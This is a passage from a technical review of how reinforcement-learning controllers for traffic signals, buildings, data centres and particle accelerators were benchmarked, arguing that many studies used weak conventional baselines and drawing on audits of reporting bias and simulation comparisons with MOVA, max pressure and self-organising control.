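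Schneider objects to fixed-time baselines because RL has matched or beaten them in nearly every study, so another win adds little information. But several of the reviewed papers trained their controllers only on traffic that arrived at a constant rate, which favours a fixed plan. In one such test, with more traffic than the junction could handle, the fixed plan beat the learned controller. In steady traffic, a well-calculated fixed plan is therefore a stronger baseline than the term "fixed-time" suggests.

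One paper in Schneider's review, by Du and colleagues, also used the fixed plan in training. It rewarded the controller when delay and waiting time were lower than they would have been under a fixed-time controller with the same arrivals, and penalized it when they were higher. This solves a problem with ordinary rewards, which fall whenever more cars arrive, even if the controller has made the right choice. But if the final test uses the same fixed plan as its baseline, it mainly shows that the training worked.

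### Learned controllers as baselines

*Traffic Signal Control via Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review of influential papers from the preceding decade, is the best available overview of the baselines used since 2020. It finds that the most common are other RL methods, including standard algorithms such as Q-learning and named systems such as CoLight, in which neighbouring junctions exchange information through a neural network. Fixed-time and actuated control are still widespread, and max pressure and other hand-written rules also appear. Model predictive control is among the rarer baselines.

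The reviewers did not draw a representative sample. They screened more than 250 publications, generally required at least 30 citations (10 for papers from 2023 and 2024), favoured prominent journals and authors, and aimed for a balance between the main families of RL. Most importantly, they accepted only papers that clearly documented their comparisons, which excluded any paper with no baseline. The citation threshold may also have favoured comparisons between learned controllers, because a system such as CoLight gains a citation whenever a later paper uses it as a baseline, and papers in this tradition tend to compare their controllers with one another's.

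The two reviews cannot establish a trend because they used different methods. Noaeen and colleagues sorted papers into groups, whereas the 2025 review counted how often each type of baseline occurred. Under the second method, a paper with one fixed plan and six learned baselines can add more to the RL total than to the fixed-time total. Still, both reviews suggest that learned controllers are usually compared with other learned controllers.

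According to the 2025 review, the use of well-known RL systems as baselines is a sign that benchmarking has matured. That is true for researchers who want to improve the learning methods, but even many such improvements may not produce a controller that beats good conventional control.

Suppose a poor fixed plan at a junction causes 50 seconds of delay per vehicle, and a first learned controller cuts this by 10%, to 45 seconds. The controllers in three later papers each cut the previous one's delay by 10%, to 40.5, 36.5 and 32.8 seconds. All four papers report their gains correctly, and the total reduction is 34%. But if a well-set actuated signal would have given 32 seconds at the same junction, the fourth controller is still slightly worse than equipment engineers could have installed at the start.

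Recent papers often compare their controllers with many learned methods but few conventional ones. *A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model* (2025), whose full title describes the method as one for real-world control, tests against seven RL methods and two conventional ones, a fixed plan and max pressure. Those nine comparators are more than any group in Noaeen and colleagues' count had, but none is an actuated signal or an adaptive system of the kind that cities buy. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025) has four rule-based baselines, including max pressure and a controller that picks the next phase at random, which the paper calls naive. Random control is useful for checking that a learned policy has learned something, but no signal owner would consider it as an alternative.

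The growing use of max pressure for comparison is an improvement, since the method at least responds to traffic, but its mixed results in *LightSim* show that it is not always a strong baseline.

Learned baselines can be weak too. Schneider describes a 2016 experiment in which Genders and Razavi gave a deep neural network the position and speed of individual vehicles. The network reduced cumulative delay by 88% and queues by 66% compared with a learned controller that had a simpler network and less detailed information. In 2018 the same researchers held the algorithm, reward, traffic and training settings constant and changed only how much detail the controller received. The most detailed version reduced average delay by 25% and queues by about 9% compared with the least detailed one, and served the same number of vehicles. The two experiments used different algorithms, and Genders and Razavi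 thought the simple network in the later one might have limited the detailed version. Even so, the results suggest that much of the original 88% came from the weak baseline rather than the extra information.

Giving every learned controller the same settings does not fully solve this problem. *Expression might be enough* (2021) trained all its RL methods with the same learning rate, memory size and sample size, and averaged the results of three runs. This prevents the authors from tuning only their own method, but a learning rate that suits one network may be too high for another. It would be fairer to give each method the same number of trial runs to find its own settings.

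### What the labels conceal

Counts like these rely on the names that authors give their baselines, and each name covers controllers of very different quality. For example, the fixed-time baselines listed in Noaeen and colleagues' review include plans calculated by Webster's method and plans from TRANSYT, a program that optimises the fixed timings of a whole network. The list also includes fixed-time signals with random offsets, which are at the weaker end of the range. On a main road, a random offset means that cars released together by one green light may reach the next junction at any point in its cycle, so the plan loses the main benefit of coordination.

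Later papers vary in the same way. *Lyapunov Function Consistent Adaptive Network Signal Control* (2022) uses the program PASSER V to set the timings and offsets of its fixed-time baseline, creating a green wave along the main road. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* takes some of its plans from real signals and others from earlier benchmarks. A plan from a real signal represents the installed controller well, but it may be years out of date. A benchmark plan makes papers comparable, but if it is poor, every paper that uses it has the same weak baseline.

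Many studies had no real signal plan to use as a baseline. In Noaeen and colleagues' sample, 100 papers (62%) tested their controllers only on invented road networks. These networks have no installed controller, so researchers have to make up any fixed-time baseline. The reviewers complain that the field lacks realistic test scenarios with a detailed map, actual demand, the existing signal timings and measurements of signal performance.

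The label "actuated" is also unclear. The 2025 review lists actuated control among the common baselines and "gap-based logic" among the less common ones, although ordinary actuated signals work by detecting gaps in traffic. Some controllers it counts as actuated may therefore work differently from the signals drivers encounter, and the label doesn't specify their settings.

The most notable missing baselines are commercial adaptive systems. The only real-world system on Noaeen and colleagues' list of comparison methods is GLIDE, a relative of SCATS that runs in Singapore. *Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), a paper about commercial systems, likewise notes that most successful RL studies do not compare their controllers with such systems. Its examples include one study whose baselines were a fixed plan and a rule that serves the longest queue, and another whose baselines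 were two fixed plans.

The reviews also don't show whether the learned controllers and their baselines had the same sensors. In Noaeen and colleagues' sample, 66% of the data sources are classed as unspecified detection devices, 17% as loop detectors, 11% as communication with vehicles, and 6% as cameras or images. Schneider writes that most researchers working with connected vehicles, which transmit their position and speed, assume that every vehicle on the road is connected. Gains reported under that assumption include the benefit of data that no city yet has.

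A better baseline does not determine which result the authors will emphasise. Noaeen and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Mashayekhi and List that combined RL with an auction between traffic streams. The new controller beat both actuated and fixed-time signals in light traffic, but fixed-time signals performed best in heavy traffic. In a count of baselines, this study appears only as one with an actuated comparator, although its results support opposite conclusions in light and heavy traffic.

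Checking the original papers would fill only some of these gaps. Of the 160 papers, 86 do not give the learning rate of their own controller, and 121 do not give its exploration rate, which sets how often it tries a random action during training. The simulator is not named in 27, and only 10 come with published code. Authors who omit these basic details of their own method are unlikely to have explained how they tuned the baseline. Anyone counting well-tuned baselines in the older literature would probably have to mark many as unknown.

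The researchers' backgrounds may partly explain the choice of baselines. Computer-related departments produced 98 of the papers without transport departments, transport departments produced 36 on their own, and the two worked together on only 11. Noaeen and colleagues also found just 11 papers with an industrial partner and one with a government partner. Computer scientists can tune a conventional signal well if they make the effort, but people who tune signals professionally seldom took part in these studies.

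There appears to be no published count of how many papers tested a learned controller against a well-tuned conventional one with the same sensors and limits. The gap is widest for the years since March 2020. Noaeen and colleagues found 27 papers from 2019 alone, more than from all of 1994 to 2008, and only 17% of their sample used deep learning, which has since become standard. Their figures therefore describe an older and smaller field. A more recent survey by Xiao, Li and colleagues, *Intelligent traffic signal control based on reinforcement learning* (2026), groups studies by method and evaluates classical RL methods under varied traffic conditions. That helps in choosing between learning methods, but counting weak baselines would require grouping the same studies by baseline.

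## Which baselines energy, industrial and accelerator studies have used

The traffic reviews count baselines by type, which does not show how many were weak. Finding that out requires reading each paper and judging its comparison. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) did this in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* for research on neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow. They excluded control problems, so their percentages are not evidence about traffic signals or boilers, but their method is a good model for counting weak baselines in control.

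### An audit of learned equation solvers

A standard solver typically divides a region of fluid into a grid and computes how quantities such as speed and pressure change over time. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. A trained neural network can often produce an answer faster, and papers usually report its speed-up over a standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim give two rules for judging whether such a comparison is fair.

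McGreivy and Hakim's first rule is to compare a network with a conventional solver at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often train a network on answers from a very accurate solver and report how much faster the network is than that solver. But the network is less accurate, and the solver would run faster on a coarser grid. In a much-cited paper by Li and colleagues, the network took 0.005 seconds and the standard solver 2.2 seconds, and the paper claimed a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated the test with a different conventional method on a much coarser grid, the network was only 7 times faster.

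The second rule is to compare with a method that is efficient for the equation being solved. Kochkov and colleagues reported a speed-up of 40 to 80 times at equal accuracy, but their standard solver was a slow one for that problem. Their network was slightly slower than a more suitable type of solver. The team later ran a similar test and also found that the better conventional solver was faster than a learned one.

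Both rules also apply to control. Two heating controllers should be compared at equal comfort, just as solvers should be compared at equal accuracy, and the conventional controller should be competent, just as the chosen solver should be efficient.

McGreivy and Hakim found papers by listing every author they knew in the field, searching those authors' publications since 2016, and following citations to two key articles. They added the co-authors of each qualifying paper to the list, which grew to 258 names. The search produced 358 candidate articles, of which 82 met their criteria by April 2023. A paper qualified only if it compared a learned solver with a standard method on speed or amount of computation, so the sample excludes papers with no baseline or only learned baselines. They judged each paper on one main result, using the number in the abstract if there was one.

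Of the 82 papers, 76 claimed that the learned solver beat the standard one, four that it did worse, and two reported similar or varied performance. Among the 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 (18%) had a strong baseline, and two were doubtful. Twenty-five of the 60 used an inefficient standard method as the baseline, and the other 35 failed only because they did not compare at equal accuracy or running time. The papers with strong baselines tended to report smaller gains.

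These verdicts rest on the judgement of two people, McGreivy and Hakim, but they passed a paper on a rule whenever they were unsure, published an explanation of every verdict, and emailed each paper's authors. They received 15 replies covering 23 articles, and six of the replies disagreed with the assessment. McGreivy and Hakim changed six entries in their table as a result.

They also repeated ten of the studies with stronger baselines, and the conventional solver beat the learned one in seven. They chose mainly highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The repeated studies do show that a stronger baseline can reverse a learned solver's reported advantage as well as reduce it.

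McGreivy and Hakim also recommend, though their rules do not require it, that authors report how often someone must use a learned solver before it repays the cost of training. That number of runs is

break-even runs = (data cost + training cost) ÷ [*t* × (1 − 1 ÷ *s*)]

where *t* is the standard solver's running time and *s* is the speed-up at equal accuracy. If generating the data and training the network take 100 hours in total, the standard solver needs 2 seconds and the network is 10 times faster, then each run saves 1.8 seconds and the network breaks even after 200,000 runs. A weak baseline makes this number look smaller by exaggerating both *t* and *s*.

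#### The test for reporting bias

Weak baselines exaggerate wins, but researchers can also make a field look more successful by leaving out losses. To look for such omissions, McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 winning papers with a sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular kind of learned solver that is usually much slower than standard methods. In all 60, the researchers had run a standard solver to check their network's accuracy, so they must have noticed how long each method took.

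Among the winning papers, 80% compared speed or computational effort in the abstract. Only 8% of the others did so, and only 12% of the others mentioned either anywhere. If authors reported speed regardless of the result, the two groups should mention it about equally often. Part of the difference may be innocent, since specialists already know that these networks are slow and authors may have seen no need to repeat it. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence of reporting bias, not proof.

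Their check of a wider set of abstracts supports the same conclusion. Of the 232 that described experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both positive and negative ones, and none mentioned only negative ones.

An earlier audit in medicine found a similar share of weak baselines. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) reviewed studies that used data from phones and other sensors to predict people's mood or stress. About 77% compared their algorithm with a guess based on the average person, although guessing each person's own usual level is often far more accurate. These two audits don't show that nearly 80% of papers on learned controllers have weak baselines too, because what counts as a competent alternative is different in each field.

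### Accelerators and particle physics

Particle accelerators guide beams with magnets and electric fields, which operators must keep adjusting as conditions change. Anzalone's survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) lists 50 works that applied RL to accelerators or other particle physics tasks, with each work's baseline and result. The table below splits the survey's totals into accelerator control and all other tasks.

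| What the work compared RL with | Accelerator control | Other areas | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| A traditional method, and RL was better | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| A traditional method, with comparable results | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A traditional method, and RL was worse | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A traditional method, with mixed results | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only human operators or their labels | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Only random or similar sampling | 0 | 4 | 4 |
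| Only other RL methods | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A reference design or known solution | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Total | 22 | 28 | 50 |

Of the 50 works, 24 compared RL with a traditional method, 11 compared it only with people, sampling or other RL methods, and 13 reported no comparison. Anzalone concludes that comparisons with strong traditional baselines are concentrated in accelerator control, the study of particle jets, and data analysis. They are largely absent from searches for new theories of particle physics.

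In accelerator control, RL won all ten comparisons with traditional methods. In the other areas it won six of 14. Accelerators may suit RL better, since operators repeat the same tasks often and many machines have fast simulators, two conditions that Anzalone considers favourable. But ten wins out of ten would also be likely if researchers seldom published losses. Even if RL won 80% of fair comparisons, it would win all of ten independent ones only about 11% of the time. Anzalone's counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

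Counting the wins also hides differences between them, because some are in speed or reliability instead of the final result. At ARES, a research accelerator in Hamburg, Nelder–Mead, a conventional search method, reached the same final beam error as the learned controller but took more steps. In a simulation of another machine, VEPP-5, a conventional optimiser found settings that delivered as much of the beam as the learned controller's best settings, though less consistently. In a third case, RL did better on a model of a complete linear accelerator but only matched conventional methods on smaller versions of the problem.

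Step counts also exclude training. On an electron beamline at CERN's AWAKE experiment, a learned controller needed a handful of steps, while numerical optimisers needed up to hundreds. The controllers at ARES, however, trained for millions of steps in a simulator. Such training is worthwhile if operators repeat the task many times, but a conventional optimiser may be better for a machine they set up only occasionally. The AWAKE controller also performed worse as the machine drifted from the conditions in which the controller had trained.

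Five of the ten wins included tests on a real machine. At NSLS-II, a ring in New York State that stores an electron beam, a learned controller reduced the beam's typical deviation to about 1 micrometre, compared with 5 for the standard orbit-correction method. This is stronger evidence than a win over a random policy, because the baseline was a conventional method designed for the same job. The other five wins came entirely from simulations or models fitted to data.

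Anzalone records the type of each baseline but not how carefully its designers tuned it. In one study, researchers tested learned control of a trigger, the system that decides which particle collisions to record, using recorded data from CMS, a large detector at CERN. A PID controller kept the recording rate within its permitted range 43% of the time. Two learned controllers did so 99% and 95% of the time but detected about 2 percentage points less of one kind of signal. The PID controller may have been badly tuned, or the task may be too hard for PID, but Anzalone's entry for the study would be the same in either case.

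The choice of measure raises a similar doubt about a study of a magnet power supply at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. In a simulation based on data from the machine, a learned controller scored about twice as well as PID, but the score was the same reward that the learned controller had been trained to maximise. A fair test would also tune the PID gains for that reward, or compare the controllers on a measure that neither was optimised for.

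The 50 works may not be representative. Anzalone began with a personal selection of articles and used the AI model Claude to help find related ones, so the survey may have missed papers that are rarely cited or hard to find. Its main advantage over most reviews is that readers can check the baseline and result of every work.

### Buildings

For heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC), reviewers often describe the usual baseline without counting how many studies use it. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a paper on building control with language models, calls rule-based control the most common practical baseline. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Building Energy Management* (2019) describes several early studies that used it. In one, a learned heat pump controller saved 7 to 14% compared with standard rules, and in another the improvement was 10%.

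The most useful record is *Benchmarking Approaches for Assessing the Performance of Building Control Strategies*, by the Bosch engineers Ceccolini and Sangi (2022). It lists the reference controllers in 50 simulation studies published between 1991 and 2021. Nine of the studies developed RL controllers, and several of those nine used more than one kind of baseline, so the counts in this table overlap.

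| Baseline in the nine RL studies | Studies |
|---|---|
| Rule-based control | 5 |
| On/off control, as in a simple thermostat | 5 |
| PID or its simpler form, PI | 2 |
| Another RL controller | 5 |
| A bound on the best possible performance | 1 |
| MPC | 0 |

None of the RL studies used MPC as a baseline, but ten of the 18 studies that developed an MPC controller compared it with another MPC controller. Some of those baselines may have been simpler versions of the same design, so they were not necessarily all strong. They could still plan ahead, unlike most of the baselines in the RL studies.

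The lack of MPC does not make all nine baselines weak. In a small house with one thermostat and no weather forecast, well-designed rules may be the best practical conventional control. But two of the nine studies used on/off control as their only conventional baseline, and one of these had no other baseline of any kind. On/off control switches the heating or cooling when the temperature crosses a limit, so it cannot use electricity prices even if the learned controller receives them.

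Nine studies are also a very small sample. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) counts 638 papers on RL for HVAC without a field test. Ceccolini and Sangi also favoured highly cited studies when they found several from the same year, so their sample may not represent ordinary papers. RL researchers who left out MPC probably didn't do so for lack of published designs, since Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,148 papers on MPC without a field test. Adapting one of those designs to a new building does take work, however.

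Large reviews sometimes combine savings measured against very different baselines. Otoo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven HVAC control optimisation for enhancing energy efficiency and indoor environmental quality*, examined 143 studies of AI in HVAC control and report average energy savings of 40% compared with "baseline cases". One study in their tables reports an 18% saving compared with rule-based control, while another reports a 20% saving after a building was renovated. An average of such results doesn't show how much a new controller would save in a building that already has good control.

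### Data centre cooling

Data centres are more critical than houses because overheated servers can fail. Kahil, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for data center energy efficiency optimization*, searched systematically for studies of learned control in data centres and found 14 that dealt only with cooling. All 14 date from 2020 to 2024, so this sample is more recent than the building studies.

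The most common baseline, used in eight of the 14 studies, was another learned controller, trained with an algorithm called PPO. The review's table lists six studies that used the default controller in EnergyPlus, a program for simulating buildings, although its text gives five. Two studies used PID. Kahil and colleagues count three uses of MPC, but one of those controllers combined MPC with RL. That leaves two studies, or 14%, with MPC that the review does not describe as learned.

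The default controller's settings may not suit the simulated data centre. If that controller overcools the servers, a learned controller can save a lot of energy by allowing a higher temperature within the safe range. An engineer might save as much by changing one setting.

Some of the 14 studies used better combinations of baselines. Guo and colleagues compared their controller with PID, MPC and three RL methods, so readers can see what learning adds to two kinds of conventional control and how the learning methods differ. Another study compared its controller with MPC and a hysteresis controller, which switches on and off at separate limits. By contrast, Chen and colleagues used only three other learned controllers as baselines, and Leindals and colleagues used only variants of the same RL method.

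### Power grids, process plants and the remaining gaps

None of these reviews covers power grids or process industries such as oil refining and chemicals, although a bad decision there can be far more dangerous than in an office. The closest parallel is accelerator equipment that uses the same kind of feedback control as many industrial plants. In a simulation of the Large Hadron Collider, a learned controller corrected the tune, a measure of how the beam oscillates, in fewer steps than a PI controller. It also coped better when some of the correcting equipment was stuck. But the learned controller sometimes stopped while it was still applying corrections, whereas the PI controller's corrections had settled near zero.

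Results like these are no substitute for a count of grid or process studies. For chemical plants, the count would need to separate PID loops retuned for the test from those left on old settings, and record whether the plant already had MPC. For power grids, it would need to record whether the baseline received the same forecasts and measurements as the learned controller, and whether both had to respect the same line and generator limits.

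Only McGreivy and Hakim judged the strength of each comparison, so in the table below only the figure for equation solvers is the share of papers with a strong baseline. The other figures show how many papers used certain types of baseline, some of which may have been poorly tuned. The traffic figures come from Noaeen and colleagues' review of 160 papers.

| Field | Papers counted | Years | Share with a strong baseline | Systematic count? |
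|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid equation solvers (not controllers) | 76 that claimed a win | 2016–2023 | 18%, plus 3% doubtful | Yes, with a verdict on each paper |
| Traffic signals | 160 | 1994–2020 | Unknown; 24% to 77% had a conventional baseline better than a fixed plan | Yes, but only of baseline types |
| Accelerator control | 22 | Up to 2026 | Unknown; 45% had a traditional baseline | No, a tally from Anzalone's survey |
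| Building simulations with RL | 9 | 2015–2021 | Unknown; none used MPC | No, a tally from Ceccolini and Sangi's list |
| Data centre cooling | 14 | 2020–2024 | Unknown; 14% used MPC without RL | Systematic search, but no verdict on strength |
| Power grids | Not covered | – | Not established | – |
| Process industries | Not covered | – | Not established | – |

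## Simulation tests of learned traffic signals against strong conventional control

A few research groups have tested learned traffic signals in simulation against strong conventional controllers. At single junctions, the learned controllers usually performed better, but their advantage was smaller than it was against fixed plans, and they often had better information about the traffic than the conventional controllers did. On networks of several junctions, the results were mixed.

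### MOVA and actuated control at single junctions

*Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021) compared three learned controllers with MOVA and with Surtrac, a commercial system in which each junction plans its own green lights from predicted arrivals and sends its forecasts to its neighbours. The researchers were based at the Alan Turing Institute and at universities in Britain and France. A British research council, the Turing Institute and the Toyota Mobility Foundation funded part of the work. TRL Software, which develops MOVA, is not listed as an affiliation or funder.

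The tests ran in Vissim, a commercial simulator. The first junction was very simple, with one lane on each of four approaches and no turning. About 2,120 vehicles passed through it in an hour, with two six-minute peaks at a rate of 3,000 an hour. The learned controllers had trained only on a constant 400 vehicles per hour in each lane. Dividing the total delay by the number of vehicles gives these averages:

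| Controller | Delay per vehicle (s) | Compared with the cyclic plan | Compared with MOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic plan | 67.8 | – | – |
| Surtrac | 13.7 | −80% | +7% |
| MOVA | 12.8 | −81% | – |
| Learned, dueling DQN | 13.4 | −80% | +4% |
| Learned, actor-critic | 12.4 | −82% | −3% |
| Learned, dueling double DQN | 10.0 | −85% | −22% |

The best learned controller cut delay by 85% compared with the cyclic plan, but MOVA cut it by 81%. One learned controller was clearly better than MOVA, one was about equal and one was slightly worse. The paper's text puts the best one's advantage over MOVA at 1 to 2 seconds per vehicle, whereas its table implies 2.8 seconds.

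The gap was much wider at a junction with three lanes on each approach. With about 3,180 vehicles in the hour, delay averaged 82 seconds per vehicle under MOVA and 43 under the best learned controller, a reduction of 48%. The learned controllers in that test could give green to only one approach at a time. In a third test, on a redrawn version of the junction, they could choose among eight combinations of greens in any order. Delay under the best learned controller was 57% lower than under MOVA.

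These differences are large, but MOVA was not fully tuned. The researchers placed its detectors as the manual prescribes, but they note that a traffic engineer would normally also adjust many of its internal parameters to suit the site. They did not optimise the design of their neural networks either, but training on a simulated junction adapts a controller to that junction, and MOVA had no equivalent. In TRL's Coventry trial of SCOOT, similar corrections at one junction turned an 11% deficit into a 3% benefit. Adjustments of that size could remove much of the 22% gap at the simple junction but probably not the 57% gap at the complex one.

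Differences in sensor data may account for more of the learned controllers' lead over MOVA. The learned controllers received the queue length in metres for each approach or lane, while MOVA had to estimate traffic from two loops per lane. The researchers suggest that finer data and the extra signal stages explain why the lead grew at the more complex junction.

Five years later, *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* gave the conventional controller better conditions. The researchers re-optimised the actuated baseline for each traffic pattern but did not retrain the learned controllers for new patterns. The learned and conventional controllers used the same standard American eight-phase arrangement, minimum green times and clearance times. The tests ran in SUMO, an open-source program that simulates each vehicle individually. The simulated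 junction had two through lanes and a left-turn lane in each direction on the main road, and one of each on the side road.

On a traffic pattern used in its training, the learned controller reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement. The reduction was 11% to 14% for through traffic on the main road and 28% to 32% for through traffic on the side road.

Unfamiliar traffic was a harder test for the learned controller. One version had trained on a single traffic pattern and another on three, and the researchers tested both on a pattern very different from any of these. The version trained on one pattern caused more delay than actuated control for eastbound traffic, both turning left and going straight. The version trained on three still beat actuated control on most movements. It did slightly worse on two left turns that only 60 vehicles per hour used, because the reward counted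 total delay, and so few drivers added little to that total.

This is good evidence that learning can beat well-timed actuated control at one junction. But part of the gain may come from the learned controller's count of the vehicles in every lane, which would require cameras or connected vehicles. The researchers kept demand between 50% and 105% of the junction's capacity. Outside that range the two kinds of controller behave alike, because the minimum greens largely determine the timing in lighter traffic and most phases run to their maximum in heavier traffic. The average saving over a whole day would therefore probably be smaller than in the test.

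### Max pressure and the length of its minimum green

Max pressure needs little setup, but one setting can completely change its rank. *LightSim* (2026) found that max pressure caused more delay than a fixed plan at a single junction, and traced this through further experiments to a minimum green time of only 5 seconds.

Each change of phase at that junction takes 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of red in all directions. In a more realistic version of the simulation, drivers also take 2 seconds to start moving, so each change loses 7 seconds. A controller that changes phase after every 5 seconds of green can then use only 5 seconds in every 12, or 42% of the time. Adding this start-up loss and random arrivals raised delay under max pressure with a 5-second minimum green from 1.1 to 40.7 seconds per vehicle. With a 15-second minimum, delay was 0.5 seconds per vehicle.

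The table gives the average queue at the junction, where 1,080 vehicles per hour arrived from north and south and 720 from east and west. The learned controllers used deep Q-learning (DQN) and PPO, and the researchers trained each one five times.

| Controller | Average queue, simple simulation | Average queue, with start-up loss and random arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5.23 | 8.89 |
| PPO | 6.89 | 10.96 |
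| Max pressure, 15-second minimum | 7.90 | 11.27 |
| Fixed plan, 30 seconds each way | 13.94 | 15.64 |
| Max pressure, 5-second minimum | 24.60 | – |

DQN's queue was 79% shorter than max pressure's with the 5-second minimum, but only 34% shorter with the 15-second minimum. In the more realistic simulation, DQN's queue was only 21% shorter than that of the better max pressure version. PPO's was 3% shorter, a difference smaller than the variation between PPO's training runs.

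The choice of measure also helped the learned controllers, because they had trained to minimise the queue. On delay, max pressure with the longer minimum and PPO both reached zero in the simple simulation, so no controller could have done better.

Another *LightSim* experiment varied the amount of traffic. With demand at capacity, DQN's queues were 5.6 times shorter than those of max pressure and 2.7 times shorter than those of the fixed plan. The larger gap probably again reflects a poor max pressure setting. Even at 70% of capacity, this max pressure controller let through only 3,546 vehicles, while the fixed plan let through 4,246. An engineer who saw max pressure fail in such light traffic would check its settings before using it as a baseline.

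A better version of the rule accounts for the time lost in switching. Al Asif and colleagues describe a controller that changes phase only if the best alternative's pressure exceeds the current phase's by a certain margin. With a 20% margin and a current pressure of 10, another phase needs a pressure above 12 to take over. The margin is larger where each change wastes more time. *LightSim* includes a rule of this kind. On a grid of 16 junctions with start-up loss and random arrivals, average delay was 32.1 seconds with that rule and 44.6 seconds with ordinary max pressure and a 5-second minimum.

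Al Asif and colleagues also tested six max pressure variants in SUMO, on a grid of 64 junctions at 56% of capacity. They tried seven decision intervals for each variant, from 6 to 24 seconds, with five runs at each. The interval strongly affected delay, and the best interval differed considerably between variants. A variant that gives more weight to vehicles near the stop line had the least delay in most cases but needed the most detailed data. They warn against treating the results as a general ranking, since the order could change with other networks and settings. A max pressure baseline run at only one interval may therefore perform far below its best.

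### From one junction to a network

Varela, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodology for the Development of RL-Based Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers*, found that coordination between neighbouring junctions can reverse a result. They simulated one junction near Lisbon's Marquês de Pombal square and then three junctions in a row, using constant traffic and made-up routes. They trained the learned controller 30 times. It had to keep a 60-second cycle, and at the start of each cycle it chose one of seven ways to divide the green time.

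| Controller | Travel time, one junction (s) | Travel time, three junctions (s) | Waiting time, three junctions (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster's fixed plan | 25.4 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
| Best fixed split | 25.0 | – | – |
| Actuated | 24.9 | 45.5 | 11.6 |
| Max pressure | 23.4 | 42.3 | 9.0 |
| Learned | 25.0 | 39.1 | 12.2 |

At the single junction, the learned controller matched actuated control and the best fixed split, but its travel time was 7% longer than under max pressure. Over three junctions, it beat max pressure by 8% and actuated control by 14%, but Webster's 1958 plan did slightly better than the learned controller.

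Varela and colleagues attribute the reversal to the timing of neighbouring signals. Max pressure and actuated control let each junction change phase whenever its own traffic required, so a group of cars released by one junction could meet a red light at the next. The learned controller and Webster's plan kept a fixed cycle at every junction. This restriction probably added some delay under the learned controller at the single junction, where max pressure could respond more freely, but it helped across three junctions.

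Constant traffic also favours Webster's plan, as in the earlier tests with steady arrivals, and the learned controller might have done better than the plan in more variable traffic. The ranking depends on the measure too. Vehicles spent 26% less time waiting under max pressure than under the learned controller, but their whole journeys took longer. A paper that reported only waiting time could have ranked max pressure first in both tests.

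#### Self-organising signals in Atlanta and Hangzhou

*Deep Reinforcement Meta-Learning and Self-Organization in Complex Systems* (2023) compared eight learned methods with self-organising control, a conventional method that did much better on an irregular network. Under self-organising control, each junction follows fixed rules using local measurements. One rule predicts arrivals over a short period and calculates how much green time would clear each queue. Another prevents any queue from waiting too long. Korecki (2022) reports in *Adaptability and sustainability of machine learning approaches to traffic signal control* that a control scheme based on this method runs in Dresden and Lucerne.

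The simulations covered a regular grid in Hangzhou and part of Atlanta, where junctions vary in spacing and number of roads. The researchers tested the controllers on the traffic used to train the learned ones and on four sets of artificial traffic that differed from it by increasing amounts. In Atlanta, self-organising control had the shortest average travel time on all five sets. On four of them, its average was about half that of GeneraLight, the best learned method, which was designed specifically for unfamiliar traffic. In Hangzhou, the two were about equal.

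The researchers tuned the self-organising controller by trying five combinations of waiting-time limits in each city. On the Atlanta traffic that differed most from the original, the average journey took 233 seconds with the best combination and 1,114 with the worst. They chose the combination after seeing its results on the test traffic, which gave this conventional controller an advantage it would not have on a real street. They also took the learned methods' results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them, so the test conditions may have differed slightly between the two sides.

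But tuning does not explain the whole result. On the original Atlanta traffic and the most similar artificial set, all five combinations gave average travel times between 83.8 and 86.0 seconds, and self-organising control again did better. The researchers suggest that Atlanta's varied road lengths and junction layouts made it difficult for the learned methods. They conclude that deep learning methods need to be tested against strong baselines that do not use deep learning.

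#### Real street layouts in RESCO

The ranking of learned controllers can also change greatly on real street layouts. *Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon, 2021) introduced RESCO, a set of SUMO test networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt with calibrated traffic. The networks for each city cover a single junction, a main road and a district. Sensors detect vehicles up to 200 metres away. The conventional baselines are the fixed plan supplied with each network, max pressure, and a greedy rule that serves the phase with the most queuing and approaching vehicles.

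Ault and Sharon first checked their versions of two published methods on artificial grids of 16 junctions. MPLight, which trains one shared network on pressure, beat max pressure by 11%, compared with 13% in the original paper. FMA2C, in which higher-level controllers set goals for groups of junctions, beat the greedy rule by 20% and a simple DQN controller at each junction by 44%.

On the networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt, both methods did worse than the simple DQN controllers in all six tasks. On the Cologne main road, average delay was 84 seconds with MPLight and 24 with DQN. In the Ingolstadt district, MPLight's training became unstable and delay eventually exceeded 200 seconds. The published table gives 78 seconds because it uses the best point reached during training, which a city would have to identify before deploying the controller.

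RESCO is weaker evidence about conventional control. It has no actuated baseline, and its three conventional controllers appear only as lines in a graph. By default, every decision lasts 10 seconds, including 3 seconds of yellow after a signal change. That interval may not suit max pressure, given what Al Asif and colleagues found. But RESCO shows that MPLight's 11% advantage over max pressure on a regular grid poorly predicted its performance on real street layouts.

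#### Later tests on grids and city networks

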